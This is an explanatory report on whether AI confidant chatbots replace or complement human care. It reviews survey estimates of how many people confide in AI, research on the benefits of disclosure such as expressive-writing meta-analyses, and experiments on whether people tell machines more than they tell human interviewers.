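# Do AI confidants replace or complement care from friends, therapists and clergy?

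## What would it mean for an AI confidant to replace human care, and how many people confide in one?

An AI confidant is any conversational AI to which a person tells private things. It may be a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or a companion app, which is a chatbot built for ongoing social or romantic conversation, such as Replika or Character.AI. The practice can be very ordinary. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, describes an American who argues with a boyfriend about how often they should have sex and writes about it to ChatGPT, but never brings it up with friends.

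Psychologists call confiding "disclosure", which means telling someone or something private facts or feelings about oneself, especially troubling ones. Most societies have established ways of hearing disclosures and helping, and this report considers three of these human institutions of care. Friends and family hear most everyday troubles. Therapists, a term that here includes counsellors and other mental health professionals, listen as a profession. Clergy listen as part of a religious office, usually within a congregation.

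The worry about AI confidants is that people will stop telling friends, therapists and clergy things they need to know. The hope is that people will tell chatbots things they had told nobody, or that using chatbots will help them work up to telling someone. Both could happen at once, for different confidences.

### What can happen to a confidence

Confiding in a chatbot is substitution if the user would otherwise have told a person and now doesn't. Another respondent to the Elon survey wrote, "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband", which is substitution if the husband would otherwise have heard the crying. If the user would otherwise have told nobody, it is an added disclosure. The arguments with the boyfriend seem to fit here, since the friends never heard about them anyway. The AI complements human care when the user confides in both the chatbot and a person, as when someone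 practices with a chatbot how to tell a sister about a drinking problem, then phones her.

These labels describe individual acts of confiding better than they describe people. The same user can cry to a chatbot instead of a spouse one day and ask it how to apologise to that spouse a few days later.

Knowing the diversion ratio, a measure economists use to study mergers, would settle most of the argument over whether AI confidants replace human care. When a shop closes, the diversion ratio to a given rival is the share of the shop's customers who switch to that rival. For confidences, it is the share of what people confide in an AI that they would have told a person had the AI been unavailable. A ratio of 60% would mean that most of what people tell chatbots would otherwise have gone to friends, therapists and clergy. At 5%, most of it would otherwise have gone unsaid. The ratio is an upper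 limit on substitution, because people still tell a friend some of those confidences later.

Whether an AI confidant replaces human care depends on what the person would have done without it, which nobody observes and even the person may not know. One respondent with bipolar II disorder tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but doesn't tell family, to avoid worrying them, or a therapist, for fear of forced hospital treatment. By this account, the chatbot adds a disclosure, since the respondent would otherwise have told neither. But people sometimes do reveal what they have kept secret for such reasons, and without the chatbot the respondent might eventually have told the therapist.

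A count of users doesn't show how many of their confidences would otherwise have gone to a person. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 people who confide in a chatbot once a month. A pollster would count the same number of users in both, even if 60,000 of those monthly confidences would otherwise have gone to a person in one city and 5,000 in the other.

Asking users what other help they have is a better way to measure replacement, but it is still inadequate. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reported on a school survey in England for which University of Oxford researchers analysed answers from 24,132 students in spring 2025. Only 662 (2.7%) had used a general chatbot for mental health support in the past year, and 92.1% of those had also had other support, from friends and family up to clinical services. This overlap is consistent with chatbots complementing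 other care, but it could also include cases of replacement, because the figure counts students over a whole year rather than individual problems. A girl who told her mother about exam stress in March but told only ChatGPT about being bullied in May would be counted in the 92.1%.

Questions about how much people rely on AI have the same problem. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* covers people who used general-purpose AI for mental health support after a specialised chatbot left the market. Of the 152 who described the role AI played in their lives, 32% called it their main source of support, 43% one of several, and 14% a backup when nothing else was available. Those who used it as a backup were probably making disclosures they would not otherwise have made. It is harder to tell whether AI replaced human support for those who called it their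 main source, because they may have had no friend to confide in before.

### How many people confide in an AI

The best current estimate is that about one in ten American adults confide in an AI. Published figures range from a few percent to well over half, mostly because pollsters asked different questions of different groups.

The one-in-ten figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of 5,119 US adults that Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran in February. It reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The question wording is in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew first asked whether people ever use a chatbot, and 49% said they do. Only those 2,605 users then saw a list of purposes that included "For emotional support or advice"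 and "For companionship". Of them, 20% said yes to emotional support and 8% to companionship. The shares of all adults are half as large because about half of adults don't use chatbots. Among all adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, double the national figure (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

A much larger figure, 27%, circulated in September 2026 after The Washington Post ran a story on the Elon survey. Some of the Post's editorial staff had helped write the questionnaire. The 27% is a share of all the American internet users whom the polling firm YouGov interviewed online in May, including those who never use AI. About a quarter of the people in the 27% use chatbots only a few times a month or a few times a year. Newsday described the sample as people who "regularly used AI for emotional and social queries",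 which could lead readers to conclude that 27% of regular AI users confide in it, but the original report doesn't support that conclusion.

The survey counted people as "AI companion users" if they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay and romantic chat. This group made up 27% of internet-using adults. Entertainment was by far the most common purpose, at 66% of the group, and people who used AI only for entertainment were still counted. Far fewer had asked for personal advice (38%), discussed their feelings (32%) or turned to AI when lonely (20%). As shares of all internet-using adults, these are roughly 10%, 9% and 5%. They are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, so the two surveys mostly agree when similar uses are compared.

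Small changes in wording can change survey results even when the same people answer. In the full tables of *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which cover 1,000 people, 32% ticked a box for discussing feelings in the past six months, but 50% agreed that they use AI "to talk through personal problems or feelings". Similarly, 17% described AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante when the choices included "mostly a tool", but 31% said yes when asked simply whether they considered it a friend.

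The third widely reported figure is from Israel. Hadar Shoval, Refoua and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, found that 29.3% of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. News reports in November 2026 rounded this to "one in three users". The researchers recruited 584 adults through an online panel in November 2025, all of whom had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the previous year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds*. Anyone who had sought support even once was counted. Hadar Shoval told the newspaper that the sample doesn't represent all Israelis. The 29.3% is best compared with Pew's 20% of chatbot users, and the remaining gap is modest given that the Israeli study asked a broader question in a different country.

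| Survey | People | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | "Ever" using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults, 20% of chatbot users |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | 4,031 US adult internet users | Any of seven uses in six months, including entertainment | 27% of internet users (about 9% for discussing feelings) |
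| Hadar Shoval and colleagues, November 2025 | 584 Israeli adult users of generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or mental health help, at least once | 29% of AI users |

How often people confide in AI matters as much as how many have ever done so. eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reported findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute that one in three people had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, all of which the headline labels "therapy". Nearly 10% used AI for these purposes weekly and 4% daily.

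Estimates vary even more among young people. The University of Ottawa reported that one in five of 39,761 Ontario students used AI for "emotional support or personal advice", compared with 2.7% of English students. A RAND survey of American youth found a share between the two. The real difference between Ontario and England is probably less than sevenfold, partly because the questions differed. A student who asks ChatGPT what to say to an ex would tick "emotional support or personal advice" but not "mental health support". The Ontario fieldwork also ran until March 2026, almost a year later than the English fieldwork, and use was growing. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) described a surge by August.

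Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* and found reports that between 3% and 70% of AI users use it this way. Their own estimate is 27%, which happens to match the Elon number, but it is a share of AI users, not of everyone online. They warn that the lack of standard definitions confounds this estimate. To fix this, McBain and colleagues propose that researchers count crises, clinical requests for help and everyday emotional talk separately, according to a summary of their August 2026 study of AI conversations by epocrates, a medical reference service. Everyday talk is probably most of what the broad surveys count.

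None of these questions is quite about disclosure. Someone who asks for help with a work email and ends up describing a panic attack may not think of that as using AI for emotional support, so Pew's figure could understate how many people confide in AI. Rainie and Husser came closest when they asked their 1,000 respondents, "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" Of those, 39% said yes, which comes to about one in ten internet-using adults. This is decent evidence that added disclosure is common, but it isn't a diversion ratio. Someone who has told one secret only to ChatGPT would answer yes, and may also have taken many smaller troubles to ChatGPT that they would once have told a friend.

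### Who confides in an AI

People who choose to confide in an AI already differ from those who don't, which researchers call selection. The clearest difference is distress. Among the 66 people in the Israeli sample with severe distress, 47% had sought support from AI, and distress predicted use better than any other psychological factor the study measured. (With only 66 people, the margin of error on that 47% would be about 12 points even in a random sample.) The Ontario students who used AI this way were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes the same pattern among college students, 18% of whom had used AI for mental health. So if a single survey finds that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who don't, we can't tell from it whether using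 chatbots made them lonelier or whether they turned to chatbots because they were lonely.

Selection can also make AI look better than it is. *From Chatbots to Confidants (2026)*, a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that people who use AI for emotional support are more likely to be married, religious, aged 25 to 44 and well off, with social and economic status the strongest predictor. People like this have plenty of others to talk to anyway. If many users are like them, AI use and human contact will be correlated in surveys even if the AI did nothing to encourage the contact, or reduced it. Need can produce the same correlation. Nearly half of the English students who used chatbots had also used formal health or social care services, and 63% still wanted more support. Students who need that much support are likely to try several kinds of help, so their visits to a counsellor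 don't show that a chatbot encouraged them to go.

In a study from Israel, people who tend to avoid closeness with others were less likely to seek support from AI, even after the researchers adjusted for distress. Contrary to a common guess, then, the people who seek this support don't seem to be mainly those who would rather not confide at all.

Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age or distress. The best solution is an experiment that randomly assigns people to talk to a chatbot or not, so that the two groups start out alike on average. The next best is to follow the same people for months. This can show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, although a divorce or a lost job may have caused both.

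## Does telling someone about your troubles do you good?

Since the 1980s, researchers have run randomised experiments on disclosure, mostly without a listener. In these experiments, people who write privately about a bad experience end up slightly better off, on average, than people who write about something trivial. A good listener probably adds a lot, but the evidence on listeners is weaker because researchers can't easily assign people at random to confide in a friend.

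### The writing experiments

To find out whether disclosure helps even when nobody responds, Pennebaker and Beall (1986), in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, had students write instead of talk. The 46 students, all taking introductory psychology at Southern Methodist University in Texas, wrote alone for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings. The researchers randomly assigned 12 of them to describe trivial things, such as their living room or the shoes they had on, as objectively as they could. The other 34 wrote about upsetting experiences of their own: 12 only about their feelings, 11 only about what had happened, and 11 about both.

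Many of the essays were harrowing. One woman had taught her brother to sail, and he drowned on his first solo outing. Students who wrote about both such events and their feelings left in a worse mood than when they arrived, while those who described shoes and trees tended to leave in a better one.

The benefit appeared later, in the student health centre's records. Students who wrote about both events and feelings averaged 0.54 visits for illness in the eleven weeks before the experiment and the same number in the six months after it. In the other three groups, the average rose from about 0.3 to between 1.3 and 1.6. Some rise was likely anyway, since the later period was longer and included the winter. The famous result is therefore based on 11 students whose average didn't rise when the other groups' did. The difference amounts to roughly a dozen visits in total and narrowly missed the usual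 threshold for statistical significance (p = .055).

Pennebaker and Beall called their results "promising rather than definitive" and pointed out a serious weakness. After the last essay, they had told the students that writing about trauma might improve health, which could have made some less likely to see a doctor. That expectation could also explain why students who wrote only about their feelings later reported fewer illnesses, although their recorded doctor visits rose as much as any other group's.

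Hundreds of experiments followed, and the method became known as expressive writing. People usually write for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. The experimenter asks them to "really let go" and explore their "deepest emotions and thoughts" about an important emotional issue, promises confidentiality, and tells them not to worry about spelling. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) reprints these standard instructions.

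### How big is the benefit?

In *Written emotional expression*, Smyth (1998) combined 13 studies of healthy people and concluded that writing compares well with other psychological treatments. The effect size was 0.49, meaning that the writers' average score was better than the control group's by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

That conclusion hasn't held up. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) pooled 146 randomised studies and found an average effect size of 0.15. Many of the studies were dissertations, so the average is less likely to be inflated by journals' preference for experiments that worked.

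With an effect size of 0.15, a randomly chosen writer will be better off than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The gap is like a one-centimetre difference in average height between two groups of men, which a researcher could measure but nobody would notice in the street. Frattaroli still thought the result had practical value, because writing costs nothing and people can do it by themselves. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes writing for treatment.

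Later meta-analyses disagree about whether even this much benefit holds for mental health. Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depressive symptoms, in 39 trials with 4,009 physically healthy adults not selected for trauma. About six months after writing, the effect was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and people who started out more depressed gained no more than the rest. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that other researchers could use brief expressive writing as a control condition when testing real treatments for depression. Guo (2023), in *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress*, pooled 31 trials of similar people and found an effect of 0.12 across all three kinds of symptom.

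| Meta-analysis | Trials | Outcome | Effect size | Average writer does better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | All outcomes, healthy people | 0.49 | 69% of controls |
| Frattaroli | 146 | All outcomes, all kinds of people | 0.15 | 56% of controls |
| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Depressive symptoms after about six months | 0.03 | 51% of controls |
| Guo | 31 | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 | 55% of controls |

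It is also unclear when the benefit arrives and what makes it larger. Guo found that it emerges only after a delay, whereas Reinhold and colleagues found a very small benefit just after the last session and none later. Frattaroli found larger effects with more sessions, longer sessions and more directive instructions, but no effect of the spacing between sessions. Guo, by contrast, found that sessions one to three days apart worked better and that the number of sessions didn't matter. Since these results change from one review to the next, they may well be noise.

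Some people may benefit even when the average effect is near zero. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* (Rude, Lantrip and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the original results have been hard to replicate, but reports better outcomes when the instructions encouraged people to accept their emotions and when writers engaged with the task. Some individual trials also had better results than the average. In a trial with 1,292 veterans, summarised in *Returning home from a full-scale armed conflict*, those who wrote about returning to civilian life had less anger and anxiety six months later than those who did no writing, and more of them had jobs. But this comparison can't separate the effect of disclosing from the effect of getting some attention and a task, because the other group got neither.

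### Why might telling help?

Pennebaker originally proposed that hiding a painful fact strains the body over the years, because it takes effort to watch one's words and suppress one's thoughts. Early surveys were consistent with this. Among people whose husband or wife had died by suicide or in an accident, those who hadn't confided in anyone were the most likely to fall ill in the following year. But people who didn't confide may also have differed in other ways that made them more likely to fall ill.

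Laboratory evidence for this theory is mixed. In the experiments reported in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, people who disclosed a lot had lower skin conductance (a measure of sweating that the researchers took as a sign of holding back) when they talked about a trauma than when they talked about their plans for the day. But it was also lower when they merely thought about the trauma, so talking can't be the whole explanation. In the 1986 experiment, seven of the 11 students who wrote only about events revealed something personal that they had told few people or nobody, yet their health centre visits still went up like the control group's. The theory could still be right if these students were holding back their feelings, but then the benefit doesn't come simply from revealing a secret.

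Research on secrets points to a different harm of silence. Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017), in *The Experience of Secrecy*, gave people a list of 38 common secrets, from lies and theft to infidelity. Participants were keeping 13 of them on average, including five they had never told anyone. In two of the studies, with 200 people each, participants estimated how often in the past month they had hidden each secret in conversation and how often they had thought about it at other times. They had hidden a typical secret about twice but thought about it four or five times. The more often they thought about a secret, the worse they said it made their lives, but hiding it more often had no such link with well-being.

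Suppose a man is hiding a debt from his wife. On this account, most of the harm comes from thinking about the debt while he drives to work or lies awake, and little comes from hiding it when she mentions money at dinner. Telling a stranger might then do him good even if he keeps hiding the debt from his wife, provided he stops going over it in his head.

This research has its own weaknesses. Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024) point out that people may badly misremember how often a fleeting thought came to them over a month. It also isn't clear that dwelling on secrets causes lasting harm. *How Much Is It Weighing on You* followed people over time and found that how burdensome a secret felt didn't predict how well they were flourishing later. Slepian's *The New Psychology of Secrecy* (2024) cites a study that surveyed people every two hours, in which bad moods also seemed to bring secrets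 to mind, so the influence probably runs both ways.

If dwelling on troubles is harmful, disclosure could help by turning repetitive thoughts into an account with a beginning and an end. In earlier writing experiments, people whose health or grades improved used few words such as "because" and "realise" at the start and many more by the last day, as though they were working out a story. Smyth and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, since people who were recovering anyway might also have started to write that way.

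*The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by Lyubomirsky and colleagues that gives better evidence of cause and effect. They randomly assigned students either to write about their worst experience or to think about it for the same amount of time. Four weeks later, the writers had higher life satisfaction, better mental health and fewer physical symptoms than the thinkers. The writing group had only twenty students, but the comparison is good because both groups recalled their worst experience and only one had to put it into sentences. However, an orderly account may not be enough by itself, since the 1986 students who wrote only about events produced one and didn't benefit.

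Disclosure might also work by getting people used to a memory. Therapists treat phobias and trauma with exposure, in which patients repeatedly face what frightens them, nothing terrible happens, and the fear fades. Writing about a car crash four nights in a row could do the same on a small scale. This would explain why the students in the 1986 study felt worse right after writing, and it fits the delayed benefit Guo found.

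The best evidence for exposure comes from people with post-traumatic stress. *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress* (Van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis, 2013) combined six studies with 633 participants and found large short-term reductions in post-traumatic and depressive symptoms compared with a waiting list. Reinhold and colleagues give the effect as 0.81, more than five times Frattaroli's average.

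But trained therapists ran those treatments. Frattaroli found that unaided writing worked no better for people with a history of trauma than for others, so the therapist's guidance and feedback probably account for much of the larger effect. Comparing the treatments with a waiting list will also have made them look better, because people on the list knew they weren't being treated yet.

### What a listener adds

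The listener has to respond, because a silent one can make things worse. In one experiment in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, participants who talked to a silent "confessor" behind a curtain said less than those who talked into a tape recorder alone.

Slepian distinguishes confessing a secret from confiding it. Confessing means telling the person you have kept it from, as when an unfaithful husband tells his wife, while confiding means telling someone else. There is little research on confessing, which can end a marriage. Confiding usually goes better than people expect. People who get support when they confide dwell less on the secret afterwards and feel more able to cope.

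Nguyen and Slepian report that people feel better about a secret when revealing it gives them a new insight. The relief of telling someone is apparently not what helps, since they also report that release alone can leave people feeling worse. Someone who keeps going over a mistake may find it hard to reach a new insight alone, but a friend can sometimes provide one quickly by asking, "Would you blame me for that?"

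People seem to know what kind of listener they need. They prefer to confide in someone compassionate, who won't judge them, and someone assertive, who will push them to do something about the problem. This makes studies of confiding hard to interpret, because they may mostly show how people fare with well-chosen listeners. Someone who told a random colleague might fare much worse. People who cope well may also be better at finding support. Unlike the writing experiments, these studies involve real listeners but no random assignment.

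Confiding also changes the relationship. People who disclose a lot tend to be better liked, and people come to like those they have disclosed to, according to a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Collins and Miller, which Igarashi, Nihei and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*. *Secret disclosure and social relationships in groups* reviews earlier work which found that people who withhold personal information tend to have less closeness and trust in their relationships.

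Confiding in someone can burden them. *Benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, which covers more than 600 people holding over 10,000 secrets, reports that the closer people were to the person who confided in them, the more often they thought about the secret. This made them feel more intimate with that person, but also more burdened. One respondent in the Elon survey would rather cry to ChatGPT than bother their husband. They may be right that confiding in him would burden him, but it could also bring the couple closer.

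### When disclosure fails or harms

The clearest evidence that talking about troubles doesn't always help comes from psychological debriefing, which emergency services and hospitals once offered widely after accidents and disasters. Usually within days or weeks, a facilitator would lead a survivor through what had happened and what they had thought and felt, in the hope of preventing later trouble. Suzanna Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, reviewed 15 trials and found that a single session didn't prevent the disorder.

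Debriefing, a single session of talking about a trauma soon after it happens, may have harmed burn patients in one trial. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, against 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had worse burns at the start, so the true difference was probably smaller. Even so, the trials give no reason to press people to talk soon after a trauma. One plausible explanation for the possible harm is that a single session stirs up the memory and ends before the person has had time to get used to it.

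Friends can also talk too much about a problem. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two friends go over the same trouble again and again, guessing at its causes and dwelling on how bad it feels. *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more became more depressed and anxious, but their friendships also improved. Boys who co-ruminated more had better friendships too, without the added distress. Children who were already distressed also went on to co-ruminate more, so some of the association runs from distress to co-rumination. Still, a talk that feels warm and brings two people closer may not help one of them, and may even leave that person worse off.

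Some confidants respond badly. A father might tell his daughter that she is making a fuss, or a friend might look disgusted. This is rare, according to Slepian, but people who get a very negative response feel less able to cope and have lower well-being. They may also learn not to confide again. Listeners who find a secret morally objectionable are more likely to pass it on as a punishment.

### Which benefits need another person?

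A person can get some of the benefits of disclosure without a listener. Writing can help them put an experience in order, get used to a painful memory and end whatever strain comes from never expressing it. One of the students who wrote about both events and feelings hadn't talked to anyone about the essays, but reported being "finally able to deal with it". The randomised evidence is mostly about these benefits, and it suggests that they are small for most people.

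People need a listener who responds if they are to get comfort or a fresh view of the problem. Those who can't stop repetitive thoughts alone also need such a listener, though one who joins in the repetition makes it worse. These benefits depend on the quality of the reply, and perhaps also on who gives it, so researchers have run experiments comparing AI and human listeners.

Other benefits, most plainly practical help, require a listener who can act after the conversation ends. A brother who hears about a gambling problem can take over the bank cards, and a neighbour who hears about a cancer diagnosis can drive to the hospital. Often the person who confides hasn't asked for this help and wouldn't have thought to. A closer relationship also depends on what happens later, because a friend who knows about a miscarriage has to remember it when someone else announces a pregnancy. Expressive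 writing excludes these benefits by design, since nobody who could help learns of the trouble, so its small average effect can't measure what a person loses by not telling a friend.

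## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

People often tell a machine more embarrassing facts than they tell a human interviewer, but the difference is moderate and doesn't appear in every study. The evidence that they share deeper feelings with machines is weaker. Nearly all the experiments use a stranger as the human listener, so they provide little evidence about what people would tell a friend.

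"More" can also mean different things. A man who gambles may be more willing to bring up his debts with ChatGPT than with his brother. He may tell it more sensitive details, such as that the money came from his daughter's savings. Or he may talk with greater emotional depth, describing his shame and not just the sums. Someone could easily do more of one with a machine and less of another.

### ELIZA and the computer questionnaires

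In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions, without understanding them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. The story shows that she wanted privacy from Weizenbaum. People often cite it as proof that we open up to machines, but nobody knows what she typed or whether she would have told a friend the same.

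Psychiatrists soon tried using computers to interview patients, and researchers reported that patients liked the computers and answered honestly. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that tested this more carefully. The experimenters asked people for personal information, from criminal records to complaints about products, and compared their answers on a computer with answers given on paper or face to face.

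| Comparison | Effect size (positive means more disclosure to the computer) |
|---|---|
| All 39 studies | 0.33 |
| Without six outlying studies | 0.21 |
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 |

An effect size of 0.62 means that a random person at the computer would disclose more than a random person facing an interviewer about 67 times in 100. Against a paper form, the figure is only 56. Since a sheet of paper can't judge anyone either, most of the extra candour probably came from taking the interviewer away, and only a little from the computer itself. (Only six of the studies tested all three formats, so the two figures come mostly from different experiments.)

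The effect also shrank over time. It averaged 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and was significantly smaller in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had become used to computers, or that on-screen forms had come to look more like ordinary questionnaires. The effect could shrink for chatbots too as the novelty wears off.

The difference was still there two decades later, at least between computers and paper. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 results from surveys of 125,672 people. People reported more drug use and other socially undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they took the survey individually. The extra reports are probably true, because people tend to hide such behaviour. For example, surveys can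 put the share of smokers as much as nine percentage points lower than biological tests do.

Gnambs and Kaspar also cite an earlier review in which, across seven studies, people who filled in a survey themselves were about 1.3 times as likely to report using illegal drugs as people who answered an interviewer. If 10% admitted drug use to an interviewer, about 13% would admit it on a form.

This evidence is all about sensitive content. The respondents had already agreed to answer questions, so the surveys can't show whether a computer makes people more willing to start talking, and a ticked box doesn't measure how deeply someone feels.

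### The interviewer who might have been a puppet

Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, led an experiment with a machine that, unlike a questionnaire, appeared to listen. Later papers on chatbots regularly cite it. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team recruited 239 adults through the classified-advertising website Craigslist and had each of them talk to a virtual woman on a screen, who nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. She began by asking where people were from, but some of her questions were much harder, including "What's something you feel guilty about?" (Abrams, 2014, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*).

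The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the interviewer was fully automated. They told the others that she was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would watch, listen and choose her replies. They separately varied whether a person or software really controlled her, so some participants who thought they were alone with a program had a hidden person choosing the replies, and vice versa.

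Afterwards, people who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged, scoring an average of 16.5 against 18.6. The paper gives the effect size as 0.75, but its own averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. These participants also did less to make themselves look good on a questionnaire (effect size 0.37). Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either result.

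The researchers then analysed video of the participants' faces. Abrams reports that people who thought no human was there showed more intense signs of sadness, but gives no figure for the difference. The facial analysis is the experiment's main evidence about emotional depth, since the questionnaires measured fear and self-presentation.

The experiment is clever because both groups talked to the same face and only their beliefs differed. But it has three problems. One is that the fear scores are self-reported and don't measure what participants revealed, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge.

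The analysis also included only 154 of the 239 people. Most of the rest seem to have been excluded because they gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled the interviewer. Excluding them made sense, since a belief can't affect people who don't hold it, but the two groups may no longer have been alike afterward.

The biggest problem with applying this comparison to friends or therapists is that participants on the human side of it thought an unseen stranger was watching them on a monitor. "It was weird, like, I don't even know these people," said one, who would otherwise have said "a lot more stuff". They may have held back because they disliked being watched by a hidden stranger, not because they would rather talk to a machine than to a sister or a counsellor.

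### Smaller, absent and opposite effects

Lucas's team next studied soldiers, who have more to lose by being honest. American service members fill in an official health form when they return from a deployment, and their answers go on their military record. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from Afghanistan. After completing the official form, the soldiers answered its three questions about post-traumatic stress again, once on an anonymous version and once with the virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form.

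This result came from only 24 people, though, because technical failures reduced the sample. They always answered the anonymous form before the interview, which gave them some practice at admitting things, and the interviewer worded the questions differently. The difference was similar in a second, larger sample but only approached statistical significance. Lucas and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a much larger difference. Soldiers who answered the checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as official screening found, so anonymity can greatly increase disclosure even without a machine to talk to.

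In one study, people disclosed more overall to a skilled professional than to a machine. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) compared a virtual agent with a clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. Each of 55 Japanese students talked to both, in random order. The students felt more rapport with the psychologist and disclosed more symptoms to him, but they told the agent more about sexual problems.

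The psychologist was bound to hear about more than the agent did, because his interview was longer and covered the students' whole lives, while the agent asked mostly about current symptoms. That difference doesn't explain the result about sex as easily, because students disclosed more about it in the shorter interview. But this result may not generalise, because the psychologist was a man and more than half of the students were women, some of whom might have told a woman what they told the agent.

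Other studies haven't consistently found the sadness that Lucas's team saw on people's faces either. *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* reports no difference in emotions, facial expressions or gaze between people talking to an avatar and people talking to a human interviewer, whether or not they had symptoms of depression. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, people found an automated interviewer less empathetic than a live one and showed less joy with it, although they rated their own engagement about the same.

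Facial expressions are an ambiguous measure of depth. People often smile out of politeness when someone is watching, so a sadder face in front of a machine could mean that the person feels more, or only that they have stopped smiling to be polite.

Another set of experiments recorded what people said aloud. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025), groups of 26, 27 and 61 people each answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists?* (2025) reports that such comparisons found no significant difference in the topics people chose. The experimenters' questions largely fixed the topics, which left little room for a difference. But the result still counts against the idea that people save their relationship troubles for machines.

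Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Kang (2010) concludes in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* that socially anxious people can disclose more to virtual humans than to human interviewers. But the 17 computer science students interviewed about confiding in virtual humans by Stuart, Cooks and Lok (2022) in *How does a virtual human earn your trust* were hesitant and uncomfortable. What people say they would do may be a poor guide to what they do, since Weisband and Kiesler mention a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more to a computer than other people did.

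### What language models change

The machines in these experiments followed scripts or had a limited stock of questions and replies. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a language model to compose a new answer to whatever the user types, so it can respond to each new detail in a story about a divorce. People could tell it much more as a result, but it could also feel more like a person and bring back the fear of judgement.

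Recent research mostly compares chatbots with one another, not with human listeners. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists?* reviews research showing that people tell language-model agents more when the agents respond with empathy than when they stick to facts. People also tend to disclose more to a chatbot that "discloses" something about itself, much as they do with each other, though the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and appropriate (*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, 2026).

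An AI that reveals too much about itself can make people feel less close to it. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, gave 193 university students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that revealed nothing about its supposed inner life, a little or a lot. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little, and less close if it went on to deep emotions. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose as it revealed more. The study measured what students thought of the counsellor, not how much they told it. The earlier research it reviews is also mixed. One self-disclosing chatbot led people to share deeper thoughts over time, while another unsettled some users.

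How much people tell a machine depends a good deal on how its developer designed it. A company could make its chatbot warmer in an update, and people might start telling it more the same week. The results of an experiment with one version wouldn't necessarily hold for the next.

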